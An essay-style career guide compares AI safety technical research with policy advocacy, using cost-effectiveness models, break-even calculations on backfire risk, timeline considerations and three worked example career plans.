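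Someone convinced that only a single project can prevent a takeover may still think it is worth the risk. They could start by researching which safeguards the project would need and asking people who fear government abuse to criticise the design. If the government decides to create such a project anyway, campaigning for those safeguards is much safer than campaigning for the project itself.

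## Combine the judgements in a cost-effectiveness estimate

A cost-effectiveness estimate combines judgements about tractability, neglectedness and backfire to compare how much one more person or dollar would reduce existential risk in policy work and in technical research. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the final number isn't very reliable. The estimate is still useful because it shows which guesses affect the choice, and some of the most disputed ones don't.

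### Dickens's model of donations

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens describes a model he built to compare donations to policy with donations to technical research. He likens preventing a catastrophe to winning an election. Your vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so it is worth most when the race is close. Similarly, a donation to alignment research matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs.

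His median guess was that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion on it, excluding research that he thinks companies do only to look safe. If he were sure of both figures, a donation would be almost worthless, but his uncertainty makes it worth much more.

To see why, imagine an election with 1,000 other voters. If you know that each of them has a 60% chance of voting for your opponent, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 29 billion. Now suppose you still expect your opponent to get 60%, but the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 80%. The chance of a tie rises to about 1 in 400, because the race might be much closer than you expect.

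The estimate also depends on which probability distribution you use for the cost of solving alignment. Suppose the cost followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $100 billion and a standard deviation of $10 billion (an invented figure). The chance that $1 billion would be enough is then about 1 in 50 billion trillion. Dickens instead used a log-normal distribution, which has a much fatter tail and treats a tenth of the median cost and ten times the median as equally plausible. If the median is $100 billion and there is a 50% chance that the cost is between $10 billion and $1 trillion, there is about a 9% chance that $1 billion would be enough.

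Others might find the comparison closer. *How hard a problem is alignment?* uses the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, as a yardstick for a very hard problem. But it guesses that researchers may already be 10–20% done, whereas on Dickens's medians all the money the world ever spends would cover only 1% of the cost.

Dickens estimated that donations to policy work were about 3 times as cost-effective as donations to research, using inputs he called "made-up numbers". Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio to more than 1,000. Research was more cost-effective if he assumed that researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government intervention.

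Dickens chose policy before he built the model. He says that if the model's result had contradicted his view, he would have changed the model, and would have changed his mind only if he couldn't find a reasonable way to make it fit. The factor of 3 is therefore better read as a more detailed statement of his opinion than as independent evidence for it.

The factor of 1,000 has a different problem. By default, the model gives alignment a 25% chance of costing less than $1 billion and a 25% chance of costing more than $1 trillion. That implies a median of about $32 billion, not $100 billion. Dickens writes that raising the lower figure to $10 billion makes extra research spending worth about zero, but a log-normal distribution with those quartiles wouldn't do that. The table gives the chance that doubling total spending from $1 billion to $2 billion would turn failure into success.

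| What the two cost figures mean | $1 billion and $1 trillion | $10 billion and $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles (a 50% range) | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Ends of a 90% range | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The chance falls sharply only in the second row, so the model may have used a 90% range. That would raise a ratio of 3 to only about 60, so other details of the model probably also contributed to the result. Someone who wants to use the 1,000 should first decide how sure they are that alignment won't be cheap, because a small change in that belief can change the answer greatly.

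The comparison also treats policy and research as separate, although a policy campaign could affect how much research companies do. One reader argued that the outcome might depend on whether OpenAI's executives give alignment research 10% or 20% of their AI systems' working time, and that they might choose 10% if they associate alignment with people who attack their company. Dickens replied that this had made him more uncertain.

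In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he still preferred policy, partly because it was much more neglected, and put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. He doesn't expect any plan to work, and called a global ban on unsafe AI "less bad than anything else I've heard". In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) says that research to make AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. A policy donation could be three times as good as a research donation and still have very little chance of changing anything.

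### What a career in safety research is worth

A donor can split money between several projects, but most people have only one career. Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to work out what one more safety researcher is worth in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* The main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of research effort
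- 3.6 working years between graduation and AGI, equal to 1.7 years of an average researcher's work because beginners produce less
- about 15,000 such years of work from the whole field
- a 70% discount because somebody else might have done the job
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations who might otherwise have died out for other reasons.

The result was equivalent to donating $13.6 million to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which save a life for about $4,000. Those donations do less good if AGI arrives soon, because AGI might end poverty or kill the people whose lives were saved. Allowing for this, the student would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to match a career in safety research.

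Hazem's figures make it possible to check how much the whole field achieves in this calculation. If the field removed the entire risk, the newcomer's share would be:

0.75% × 90 billion × 30% × (1.7 ÷ 15,000) = about 23,000 lives

But at $4,000 a life, $13.6 million would save only 3,400 lives. The field must therefore remove about 15% of the risk, which three doublings would do if each removed 5%.

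Dividing that 15% equally among all the years of work gives the average effect, which is larger than the marginal effect. Hazem took the idea of a fixed cut per doubling from a comment on Jordan Taylor's 2022 estimate. According to the same comment, a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people would have, so the second 500 add less than the first.

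Under the doubling rule, the average effect equals the marginal effect multiplied by the number of doublings and by 0.69. After three doublings, the average is about twice the marginal effect. For a field that has grown from one person to 600, which is just over nine doublings, the average is more than six times the marginal effect.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also uses the average. Its middle estimate assumes 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, and divides the benefit equally among them, which gives one life saved for every five minutes of work. The pessimistic estimate is one life per year of work, about 25,000 times less. The paper has no figure for governance or advocacy.

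Hazem's estimate also wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. The group's actual estimate in 2022 was 25%, 33 times as high. Hazem added a correction from a member of the group almost six weeks after the article appeared. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the wrong figure had come from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The article is now meant only to show what very sceptical assumptions would imply.

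The correction makes a career in AI safety look roughly 33 times as valuable compared with donating to GiveWell's charities. But it doesn't help someone choose between research and policy, because it multiplies the value of both by the same number.

### A worked comparison of research and policy

The next calculation applies the doubling rule to both kinds of work. It is only an illustration. Suppose the risk is 20% and each doubling of effort in a field removes 5% of it. One doubling then cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, from 20% to 19%. In a field of *N* people, one more person is about 1 ÷ (*N* × ln 2) of a doubling, where ln 2 is about 0.693. So:

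cut in risk from one more person = 20% × 5% ÷ (*N* × ln 2)

| Field | People | Cut in risk from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, worldwide | 600 | 0.0024 percentage points |
| Policy advocacy, United States | 56 | 0.026 percentage points |
| All policy and other non-technical work, worldwide | 500 | 0.0029 percentage points |

A new advocate does almost 11 times as much good as a new researcher, but a new policy worker of any kind does only 1.2 times as much.

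So far the example has ignored backfire. Suppose policy work either helps by the amount in the table or does an equal amount of harm, while research never does any harm. If the chance that policy work helps is *p*, its expected effect is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, times the figure in the table. Policy and research are then equally good when:

(2*p* − 1) ÷ policy staff = 1 ÷ research staff

*p* = ½ × (1 + policy staff ÷ research staff)

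With 56 advocates, this break-even probability is ½ × (1 + 56 ÷ 600), or 54.7%. With 500 policy staff, it is 91.7%. Someone who thinks policy work has a 70% chance of helping should therefore prefer advocacy if the count of 56 is right, and research if the count of 500 is right.

The 20% and the 5% no longer appear in the formula. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Dickens's figure for catastrophe is about 130 times as high. Dickens and the forecasters would disagree about whether to work on AI at all, but they would get the same break-even probability if they agreed about everything else.

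Karnofsky's warning that the odds of doing good may be worse than 51/49 is about AI safety work in general. If policy work and research both have 51/49 odds, their effects shrink by the same factor, and an advocate is still almost 11 times as useful as a researcher. If only policy work had those odds and research were harmless, an advocate would cut the risk by only 0.02 × 0.026, or about 0.0005 percentage points, much less than a researcher. Anyone who uses the warning as an argument against policy therefore has to explain why research would have better odds.

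### Which people to count

The next table replaces the round numbers in the example with the latest counts, using both the 620 technical researchers on the September 2025 list and the looser total of 900.

| Policy field | People | Break-even with 620 researchers | Break-even with 900 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advocates | 56 | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Staff of advocacy groups, worldwide | 79 | 56.4% | 54.4% |
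| US policy researchers | 202.5 | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| Everyone in policy and other non-technical work | 490 | 89.5% | 77.2% |

The definition of the policy field affects the result much more than the count of researchers does. With 620 researchers, the break-even is 58% if a would-be lobbyist in Washington counts 100 people in the policy field instead of 56. The lobbyist's number doesn't apply to a would-be policy researcher, because more people already do policy research.

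The counts are also becoming outdated. If this year's research fellowships doubled the technical field to 1,240 people while the number of American advocates stayed at 56, the break-even would fall to 52%. If the new political money instead paid for 100 more advocates, the break-even would rise to 63%. For someone who will spend two years training, the relevant counts are the ones they expect when they finish.

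Strictly, the doubling rule concerns all the work a field has done, not the size of its current staff. Earlier estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical people. If both groups grew steadily until 2025, they did about 1,380 and 885 person-years of work over those three years. Using those totals for policy as a whole lowers the break-even from 89.5% to 82%. (Including work before 2022 would probably lower it further, since the technical field was larger then too.)

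A donor should compare funding instead of staff numbers. Dickens cites quick estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research, which would put the donor's break-even below 55%. That is close to the figure for American advocates, but the funding estimates are less reliable than the staff counts.

### What could reverse the answer

The least reliable assumption is that doubling the number of people in either field would reduce the risk equally. It implies that 56 more advocates would reduce the risk as much as 600 more researchers, but nobody has measured the effect of either.

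Greenblatt's risk estimates give a rough check on whether 5% is plausible for advocacy. He puts the risk of takeover at 45% in roughly today's conditions and 26 percentage points lower under a strong international agreement. Cutting the 45% risk by 5% of its value would remove 2.25 points. If advocates did this only by making the agreement more likely, 56 more of them would have to raise its probability by almost 9 points. *AI 2040* puts the total chance of such an agreement at only 3–15%, so a 9-point increase seems far too large.

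To cut the risk by 1%, the advocates would need to raise the probability by 1.7 points, which is easier to believe, and weaker laws could provide part of the reduction. If doubling the number of advocates removes 1% of the risk and doubling the number of researchers removes 5%, the chance that advocacy helps must be 73.3%, rather than 54.7%, for it to match research. If doubling the number of advocates removed less than 0.47% of the risk, advocacy would be worse than research even if it never backfired.

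The figure for research may be too high as well. If Shlegeris is right that companies already know of dozens of useful safety measures but lack the time or desire to adopt them, doubling the number of people inventing more might remove much less than 5% of the risk. If it also removed 1%, the break-even would return to 54.7%.

The example also compares American advocates with researchers worldwide. This is partly reasonable, since a developer in California can use a method from London, but American rules may do little about systems that foreign companies build. If American policy could affect only 60% of the risk (an invented figure), doubling the number of American advocates would remove 3% of the total risk instead of 5%. The break-even would be 57.8%, a much smaller change than the previous correction made.

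The assumption that research is harmless is easier to reject, and it biases the example against policy. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how a real improvement in safety could raise the risk. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. At first the chance is 30%, so the company waits. Then researchers get the chance down to 9%, and the company releases the system. Their work made the system much safer but increased the danger from 0% to 9%, at least until someone less careful released a similar system. (The percentages are invented.)

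One reader of Hazem's article said its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. Hazem suggested allowing for a 10% chance that research raises the risk. Another reader mentioned a model from Rethink Priorities, whose default settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. If harm and benefit are the same size, the expected value of research is 60% lower than if every effect were good, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

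The example also assumes that a policy failure does only as much harm as a success does good. A law that prevents a better one for ten years could do much more harm.

The table shows what each change does on its own, with 600 researchers and the other assumptions as before.

| Change to the example | Break-even for 56 US advocates | Break-even for 500 policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| None: policy can do as much harm as good, and research is harmless | 54.7% | 91.7% |
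| Research has only a 70% chance of helping, with equal possible harm | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| A policy failure does twice as much harm as a success does good | 69.8% | 94.4% |
| Doubling the policy field removes 1% of the risk, not 5% | 73.3% | policy is always worse |

Advocacy remains the better option under any one of these changes if it has a 75% chance of helping, but several mild changes together can make research better. Suppose doubling the number of advocates removes 2% of the risk, and advocacy has a 65% chance of helping. An extra advocate then does about 1.3 times as much good as an extra researcher. If the chance of helping is 60% instead, the advocate does only 0.9 times as much, and few people can estimate that chance precisely enough to choose between 60% and 65%.

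For policy work in general, the choice is close from the start. In the original example, policy needs about a 92% chance of helping, which is hard to defend given the many ways it could backfire. Policy compares much better if research could also backfire. Someone who thinks research has a 70% chance of helping should prefer policy as a whole if its chance is above 67%, so they only need to think policy is about as safe as research. In that case, the decision depends on the particular jobs on offer.

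### Whether to rely on such uncertain numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities that many of these estimates start from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast. AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Nor do they have a theory of AI catastrophe comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think gives a false impression of precision.

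A forecaster with an excellent record could still be very bad at estimating the chance of extinction, because such records come mostly from ordinary questions. Accuracy scores also barely change when someone exaggerates tiny risks. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happens. Someone who gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is 0.01% is wrong by a factor of 100, but this worsens their score by only about 0.0001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

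Hazem's mistake supports their case. The wrong figure of 0.75% looked reasonable because it fell between the estimates of the tournament's forecasters and its subject experts. If someone copied a bridge's weight limit wrong by a factor of 33, an engineer would probably notice at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly arguing about what governments should do. A government that restricts companies because of a probability owes them a justification they could accept, and it can usually choose measures that make sense whether the risk is large or small. But a graduating student can't postpone the choice until better evidence arrives. Taking an ordinary job is also a choice, and a student who refuses to write down probabilities will still choose based on some belief about what works. The student is also mostly risking their own time, so they don't need to persuade everyone else that their estimate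 is right.

This reply is less convincing for someone who chooses policy advocacy, because they may have to ask the government to act on the same kind of guess. Legislators who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor will probably reject a costly pause but might accept incident reporting, which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were tiny. An advocate who plans to campaign for a pause should allow for this opposition when estimating the chance of success.

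The break-even formula doesn't use the probability of catastrophe, the number Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. But it still needs the value of a doubling and the chance of doing harm, and the evidence for those is no better. They may be even harder to estimate, since forecasters have at least held tournaments on the probability of catastrophe.

The estimate also describes an average recruit, and few recruits are close to average. One person replying to *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that technical researchers who would all count as exceptional may differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, the average depends mostly on a few people at the top, and a typical recruit will have much less impact than the average.

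A sensible way to use these numbers is to replace each guess with a range and see whether the answer changes. Hazem suggests acting on a comparison between careers only if one looks at least five times as good as the other. Dickens's factor of 3 and the factor of 1.2 for policy work in general are both too small to meet that standard. The factor of almost 11 for American advocates is large enough, but it falls below five if doubling their number removes less than about 2.3% of the risk. The same happens if a doubling could remove the full 5% but could instead add as much risk, and the chance that it helps is less than about 73%.

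## Match the estimate to one person's skills, position and time

An estimate for the average recruit can give the wrong answer for a particular person. Suppose policy work does three times as much good as technical research on average, the ratio Dickens guessed for donations. Someone four times as productive as the average researcher, but only average at policy, would still do more good in research, by 4 units to 3. If they were also twice as productive as the average policy worker, they would do more good in policy, by 6 units to 4. At this ratio, research is the better choice only if their productivity relative to the average is more than three times as high in research as in policy.

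Matching the estimate to one person follows 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, which treats personal fit as a multiplier on a career's average impact. According to the EA Forum's *Personal fit*, the answer can change when people coordinate. Say two friends have to fill one research post and one policy post. The first would do 4 units of good in research or 6 in policy, and the second would do 1 in research or 4.5 in policy. If the first takes the policy post, they achieve 7 units together. If they swap, they achieve 8.5, so the first should do research, even though policy would be the better choice if they were deciding alone.

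### How much people differ, and how well anyone can predict it

Few people in ordinary jobs are three times as productive as the average. In many of these jobs, the best tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average per person, and the best hundredth produce 3–4%, or three to four times the average, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). Where output is very unequal, as with scientific citations or startup profits, the best tenth account for between a third and almost all of it, or 3 to 10 times the average per person.

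Some of this inequality is luck or fame, since scientists tend to cite papers that others already cite. But scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict how much people later publish, and early results predict a scientist's lifetime output even after allowing for luck. 80,000 Hours concludes that moving from a field where you would be at the 80th percentile to one where you would be at the 90th or 95th could make your expected output several times larger, if the fields are like science.

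Evidence about political work is much weaker, and the best of it covers lawmakers rather than staff or lobbyists. Researchers at the University of Virginia score members of Congress on how many bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how important the bills are. They rated 23% of representatives and 19% of senators highly effective in the last completed Congress. The Society Pages reports that committee chairs, members of the majority and long-serving members score higher. An average aide to a committee chair may therefore achieve more than a brilliant aide to a new member of the minority.

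Small differences in political skill could still matter a lot, because an advocate can fail at any of several steps. Suppose she has to get a meeting, win the official's trust, supply usable text and keep support until the vote. Raising her chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% would raise her chance of completing all four from 41% to 66%.

Selectors struggle to predict who will do well, even with a lot of information. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares research fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them in three cohorts (MATS, 2026). The percentages probably understate how well applications predict performance across the whole pool, because MATS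 had already rejected the weakest applicants.

If a test explains a quarter of the variation in performance, someone who scores better than 98% of people on it should expect to outperform about 84% of them. So a student with excellent grades shouldn't assume they would be four times as good as the average researcher. Having produced work that other researchers already use is better evidence of ability than grades. A single rejection is also weak evidence that someone would do badly.

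### What policy careers require

Most US federal jobs require citizenship, and nearly all of the influential ones require living in Washington or spending a lot of time there. Some jobs in Congress are open to green card holders, though 80,000 Hours warns that these are even harder to get without citizenship. Many think tanks hire non-citizens.

Party ties limit which policy jobs a person can get. Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and a past donation to one party can keep someone out of jobs with the other. A known Democrat has little chance of a political appointment before January 2029, because a Republican White House chooses the appointees until then. But Democrats will run the committees of both houses from January 2027, so their committee staff will have more influence than in 2026.

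Jobs in intelligence and defence often require a security clearance, which can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs generally rules people out, including marijuana use where state law allows it. This is already relevant to someone who might want such a job in three years.

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Experienced people can enter higher up, and junior think tank jobs let beginners publish and meet officials before moving into government. People can also work in state governments, which act faster than Congress and attract fewer applicants, though Congress may override their laws.

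Hiring managers say many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, based on 23 interviews in late 2025, identifies direct government experience as the main gap in governance hiring. Interviewees thought people had to learn much of how government works on the job, including when to raise an issue and how to work with opponents. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding is less certain.

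### What technical careers require

Technical research has few formal barriers but a lot of competition. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers in summer 2026.

The figures for the separate tracks don't suggest that policy is easier to enter. Of the 445 applicants who chose policy and strategy, 17 got offers (3.8%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who chose empirical research (6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people are in both groups.

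The shortage of senior researchers explains part of the competition. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to spend still turn beginners away. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers most want people who can lead work without help. The managers MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and they expected judgment about which experiments are worth running to become more valuable.

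Computing power limits what outsiders can study. According to its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over the ten-week programme. That pays for many experiments on existing models, but not for training a leading one.

Researchers outside the companies usually pay to send questions to the strongest models and can't see the models' internal computations, so they study openly released models and hope the results carry over. Some work exists only inside the companies, such as making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

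Someone with technical skills doesn't have to be a researcher. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security jobs advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board. Among postings from AI companies, 49% listed information security skills and 37% listed research skills. An experienced security engineer may therefore have better prospects than a junior researcher, although many vacancies never appear on the board and the data don't include how many qualified people apply.

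### Whether the work will come in time

A career can reduce the risk only if it produces results before companies and governments have settled how to handle AI systems capable of takeover. Estimates of when such systems will arrive vary by decades. Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research is the end of 2028, and in *AI 2040* superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments slow development. Others don't expect AI to match people at most work until around mid-century or later.

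The table gives rough estimates of how long each route takes before someone's work could affect a law, a company's practices or other researchers.

| Starting point and route | Time to influence |
|---|---|
| Lawyer or aide whom legislators already trust | a few months to a year |
| Experienced machine learning researcher who moves to safety | six months to a year |
| Doctoral student who changes topic or joins a fellowship | one to two years |
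| Graduate who trains as a safety researcher | two to four years |
| Graduate who enters policy through a fellowship | two to four years |
| Entry-level civil servant who rises to a senior post | ten years or more |

Programme calendars account for much of the delay. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people in US policy jobs, closed applications for its 2027 fellowship on 30 August 2026, according to Rutgers. Fellows start work in spring or summer 2027 (Opportunity Desk, 2026). If Horizon keeps to this calendar, someone who discovers the fellowship in December 2026 will start in mid-2028, about six months before Kokotajlo's median date.

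The table compares a one-year route with a five-year one, assuming that the decisive period has the same chance of beginning each year if it hasn't already begun. The last column shows how much more good the five-year route must do, if finished in time, to be worth choosing.

| Median time until the decisive period | One-year route is in time | Five-year route is in time | Five-year route must do |
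|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 18% | 4.0 times as much good |
| 5 years | 87% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 93% | 71% | 1.3 times |
| 20 years | 97% | 84% | 1.1 times |

Someone might be able to do three times as much good in policy as in research, but the policy route would take them five years and the research route one. They should choose research if their median AI timeline is two years, and policy if it is five.

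Averaging a short and a long timeline can understate how much more good a slower route has to do to match a faster one. Someone who thinks medians of 2 and 20 years are equally plausible has an 84% chance of being in time with the one-year route and a 51% chance with the five-year route, so the five-year route has to do 1.6 times as much good. Using the average median of 11 years would lower that to 1.3 times.

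The model underestimates the value of slow routes, because most people do something useful before they reach a senior post and the decisive period might last for years. It also overestimates the value of policy work, because an advocate may need influence well before a rule has to work. SB 53, for example, took effect more than a year after the veto of SB 1047. Research has a similar delay if companies take a long time to adopt it.

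These estimates affect whether a student should take a two-year policy master's degree. The delay reduces the value of the work that follows by about 7% if their median timeline is 20 years, and by half if it is two years. A student with short timelines should look for ways to do work that could be useful within a year, such as changing their thesis topic. One with long timelines can reasonably take the degree if it opens up much better jobs.

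Senior people gain less from changing fields, because they give up an advantage that others would need years to build. A researcher who could supervise four juniors may do more good by moving to a safety organisation than by learning how Congress works. A former committee director could brief legislators next month but would take years to become a good researcher.

### Giving money where you can't work

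The value of a donation depends on whom the donor funds, not on the donor's talent for the work. Someone who dislikes meetings can do research and pay part of a lobbyist's salary. Suppose an extra lobbyist costs $200,000 a year and does three times as much good as the average researcher. A researcher who gives $20,000 a year pays for a tenth of the post, which adds about 30% of the good an average researcher does.

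Funding a lobbyist works only if the group has someone good to hire. If it has money but can't find a lobbyist, the donor should give elsewhere, and a person with the right experience should consider applying. For the donor in the earlier tax example, a lobbying group also has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as a charity to be an equally good use of the money.

People who may want a government job should be careful about political donations, because gifts to candidates appear in public records and can tie them to a party. US law bars foreigners without a green card from giving to candidates or super PACs, but they can usually support a nonprofit's lobbying if the money doesn't go towards elections.

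A donor can also change their mind more easily than someone who has spent four years training. If a group achieves nothing this year, the donor can give to another one next year.

### Cheap ways to test fit

80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends starting with the quickest tests: two to five hours of reading, then two to 20 hours of conversations, then a project of one to four weeks. It suggests an internship or a degree only after those. You can stop when your answers stop changing or you run out of the time you set aside.

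How much testing is worthwhile also depends on timelines. Suppose the better career for you does twice as much good each month as the worse one. Without a test you have a 50% chance of choosing it, and two months of testing would raise that to 65%. Testing then increases the good you can expect to do by about 6% if you have five years, but by less than 1% if you have two, because the lost months nearly cancel the benefit. Someone with short timelines should test for a few weeks, preferably by doing work that is useful in itself.

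A good test resembles the job, and someone who has hired for that job judges the result. For policy, you could respond to an agency's public consultation on a proposed rule, which is usually open to foreigners too. You can learn little from an agency's silence, but you could ask a former official how your response compares with those that changed a rule. For research, you could reproduce a published experiment and change one thing. 80,000 Hours advises against spending much more than a month on independent policy research without funding or very encouraging feedback.

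Applications are also tests, though they can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours applying to MATS without getting an offer. At 22 hours per application and a 5.7% chance of success, an offer takes about 385 hours on average, or nearly ten working weeks. Most applicants drop out earlier and spend less time. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that low acceptance rates put people off too easily, since your own chance may be higher than average.

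Beginners can also take a course. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should build their skills, and courses from BlueDot were the most common recommendation. One of these, on AI governance, takes six full days.

### A machine learning doctoral student without US citizenship

For example, a third-year student at an American university might have published two papers on language models, one with code that other researchers use. She estimates that she would be 2.5 times as productive as the average safety researcher but half as effective as the average policy worker, because many policy jobs are closed to her. If the average safety researcher does 1 unit of good and the average policy worker does 3, she would do 2.5 units in research and 1.5 in policy.

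She should do technical research and start now by moving her thesis towards safety. Evaluating AI models for dangerous abilities would suit her, since regulators need those evaluations too. If she wants to support lobbying, she can donate.

Her quickest test is to spend four weeks reproducing a published evaluation and checking whether it still works on a newer open model. She should send the results to two safety researchers and ask whether they would supervise her. If they would, she can check that her visa allows a paid fellowship and then apply to MATS, which now runs three programmes a year.

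She should look at security or engineering jobs instead if both researchers are lukewarm and two fellowships reject her before a mentor reads her application. She should try technical governance if officials or a think tank want to use her evaluation in a rule. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship that people can do remotely except for two weeks in Washington, according to Opportunities for Africans. The institute can legally support fellows in many countries, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026).

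She might also work for another government. The UK's AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs in Zurek's data and asked for research skills in 54% of its postings. She would need to check each job's nationality rules. She should review the plan after six months, and again if she graduates or gets a green card.

### A US lawyer with legislative experience

The second person has practised law for 12 years, four of them as counsel to a state senate committee. She has donated to Democrats. She would need years to become a competent machine learning researcher, but she already knows how to turn a vague demand into a clause that can get through committee.

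She should go into policy and apply for committee jobs in the new Congress straight away. State legislatures and groups that draft bills are good alternatives. She should apply for policy jobs as well as legal ones, because only 44 of the 3,654 postings Zurek studied listed legal skills, while 890 listed policy skills. If she needs help moving into policy, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (La Follette School of Public Affairs, 2026) describes a programme that supports mid-career people for three to 12 months. Her donations probably rule out political appointments for now, but they should not rule out a senior civil service job. The advice against low-level posts doesn't apply to a job at that level.

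Her test could take two weeks. She could rewrite SB 53's definition of a reportable incident so that it covers a break-in that injures nobody, have a security engineer look for loopholes, and show the text to two committee lawyers. If a government consultation on AI incidents is open, she can submit the same work as a response.

It would be a good sign if either lawyer asked for changes or introduced her to a colleague. 80,000 Hours says people trying to enter a new part of Washington often have 20 to 30 informal conversations. If she has that many and nobody asks for a second meeting, she should stop looking for committee work and apply to agencies that enforce existing laws. If that fails too, she could keep practising law and donate. She should review the plan in September 2027, when California's legislature finishes its work for the year, or sooner if Congress passes a law that overrides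 state laws.

### An undecided graduate

The third person is an American with an economics degree who can program a little and has no strong preference for either field. His median estimate is that the decisive period is ten years away. He has no track record showing a large advantage in either field, so a confident estimate of his fit would be mostly guesswork.

He should prepare for technical governance while testing whether he is better at the technical or the policy side of it. Zurek found that 11% of the postings required both research and policy skills, the most common pair. Preparing for technical governance also leaves him able to move into either technical research or policy work. He shouldn't take a junior civil service job just to get into government, or spend years on routine programming that AI may soon do.

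In January he could take the six-day governance course and talk to five people, including at least one who has left policy work and one who has left technical safety research. He could then spend two weeks reproducing a small safety experiment and two weeks writing a four-page memo on a current AI bill. A researcher should judge the experiment and a legislative aide should judge the memo, and each should say whether they would interview the person who produced it.

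He should apply for research fellowships if only the researcher says yes, and to Horizon and think tanks if only the aide does. If both say yes, that would support technical governance. If both say no, that would be weak evidence after four weeks' work, so he could improve the better piece and try once more. If that fails, he should consider operations or communications, which GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists among the field's most in-demand work.

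He should make a first decision by the end of March 2027, which leaves time to prepare for Horizon if it again closes applications in August. He should review it in December, once he knows how far his applications got. If his median has fallen to two years by then, he should take the most useful job he can start immediately, even if another job would offer better prospects in 2032.
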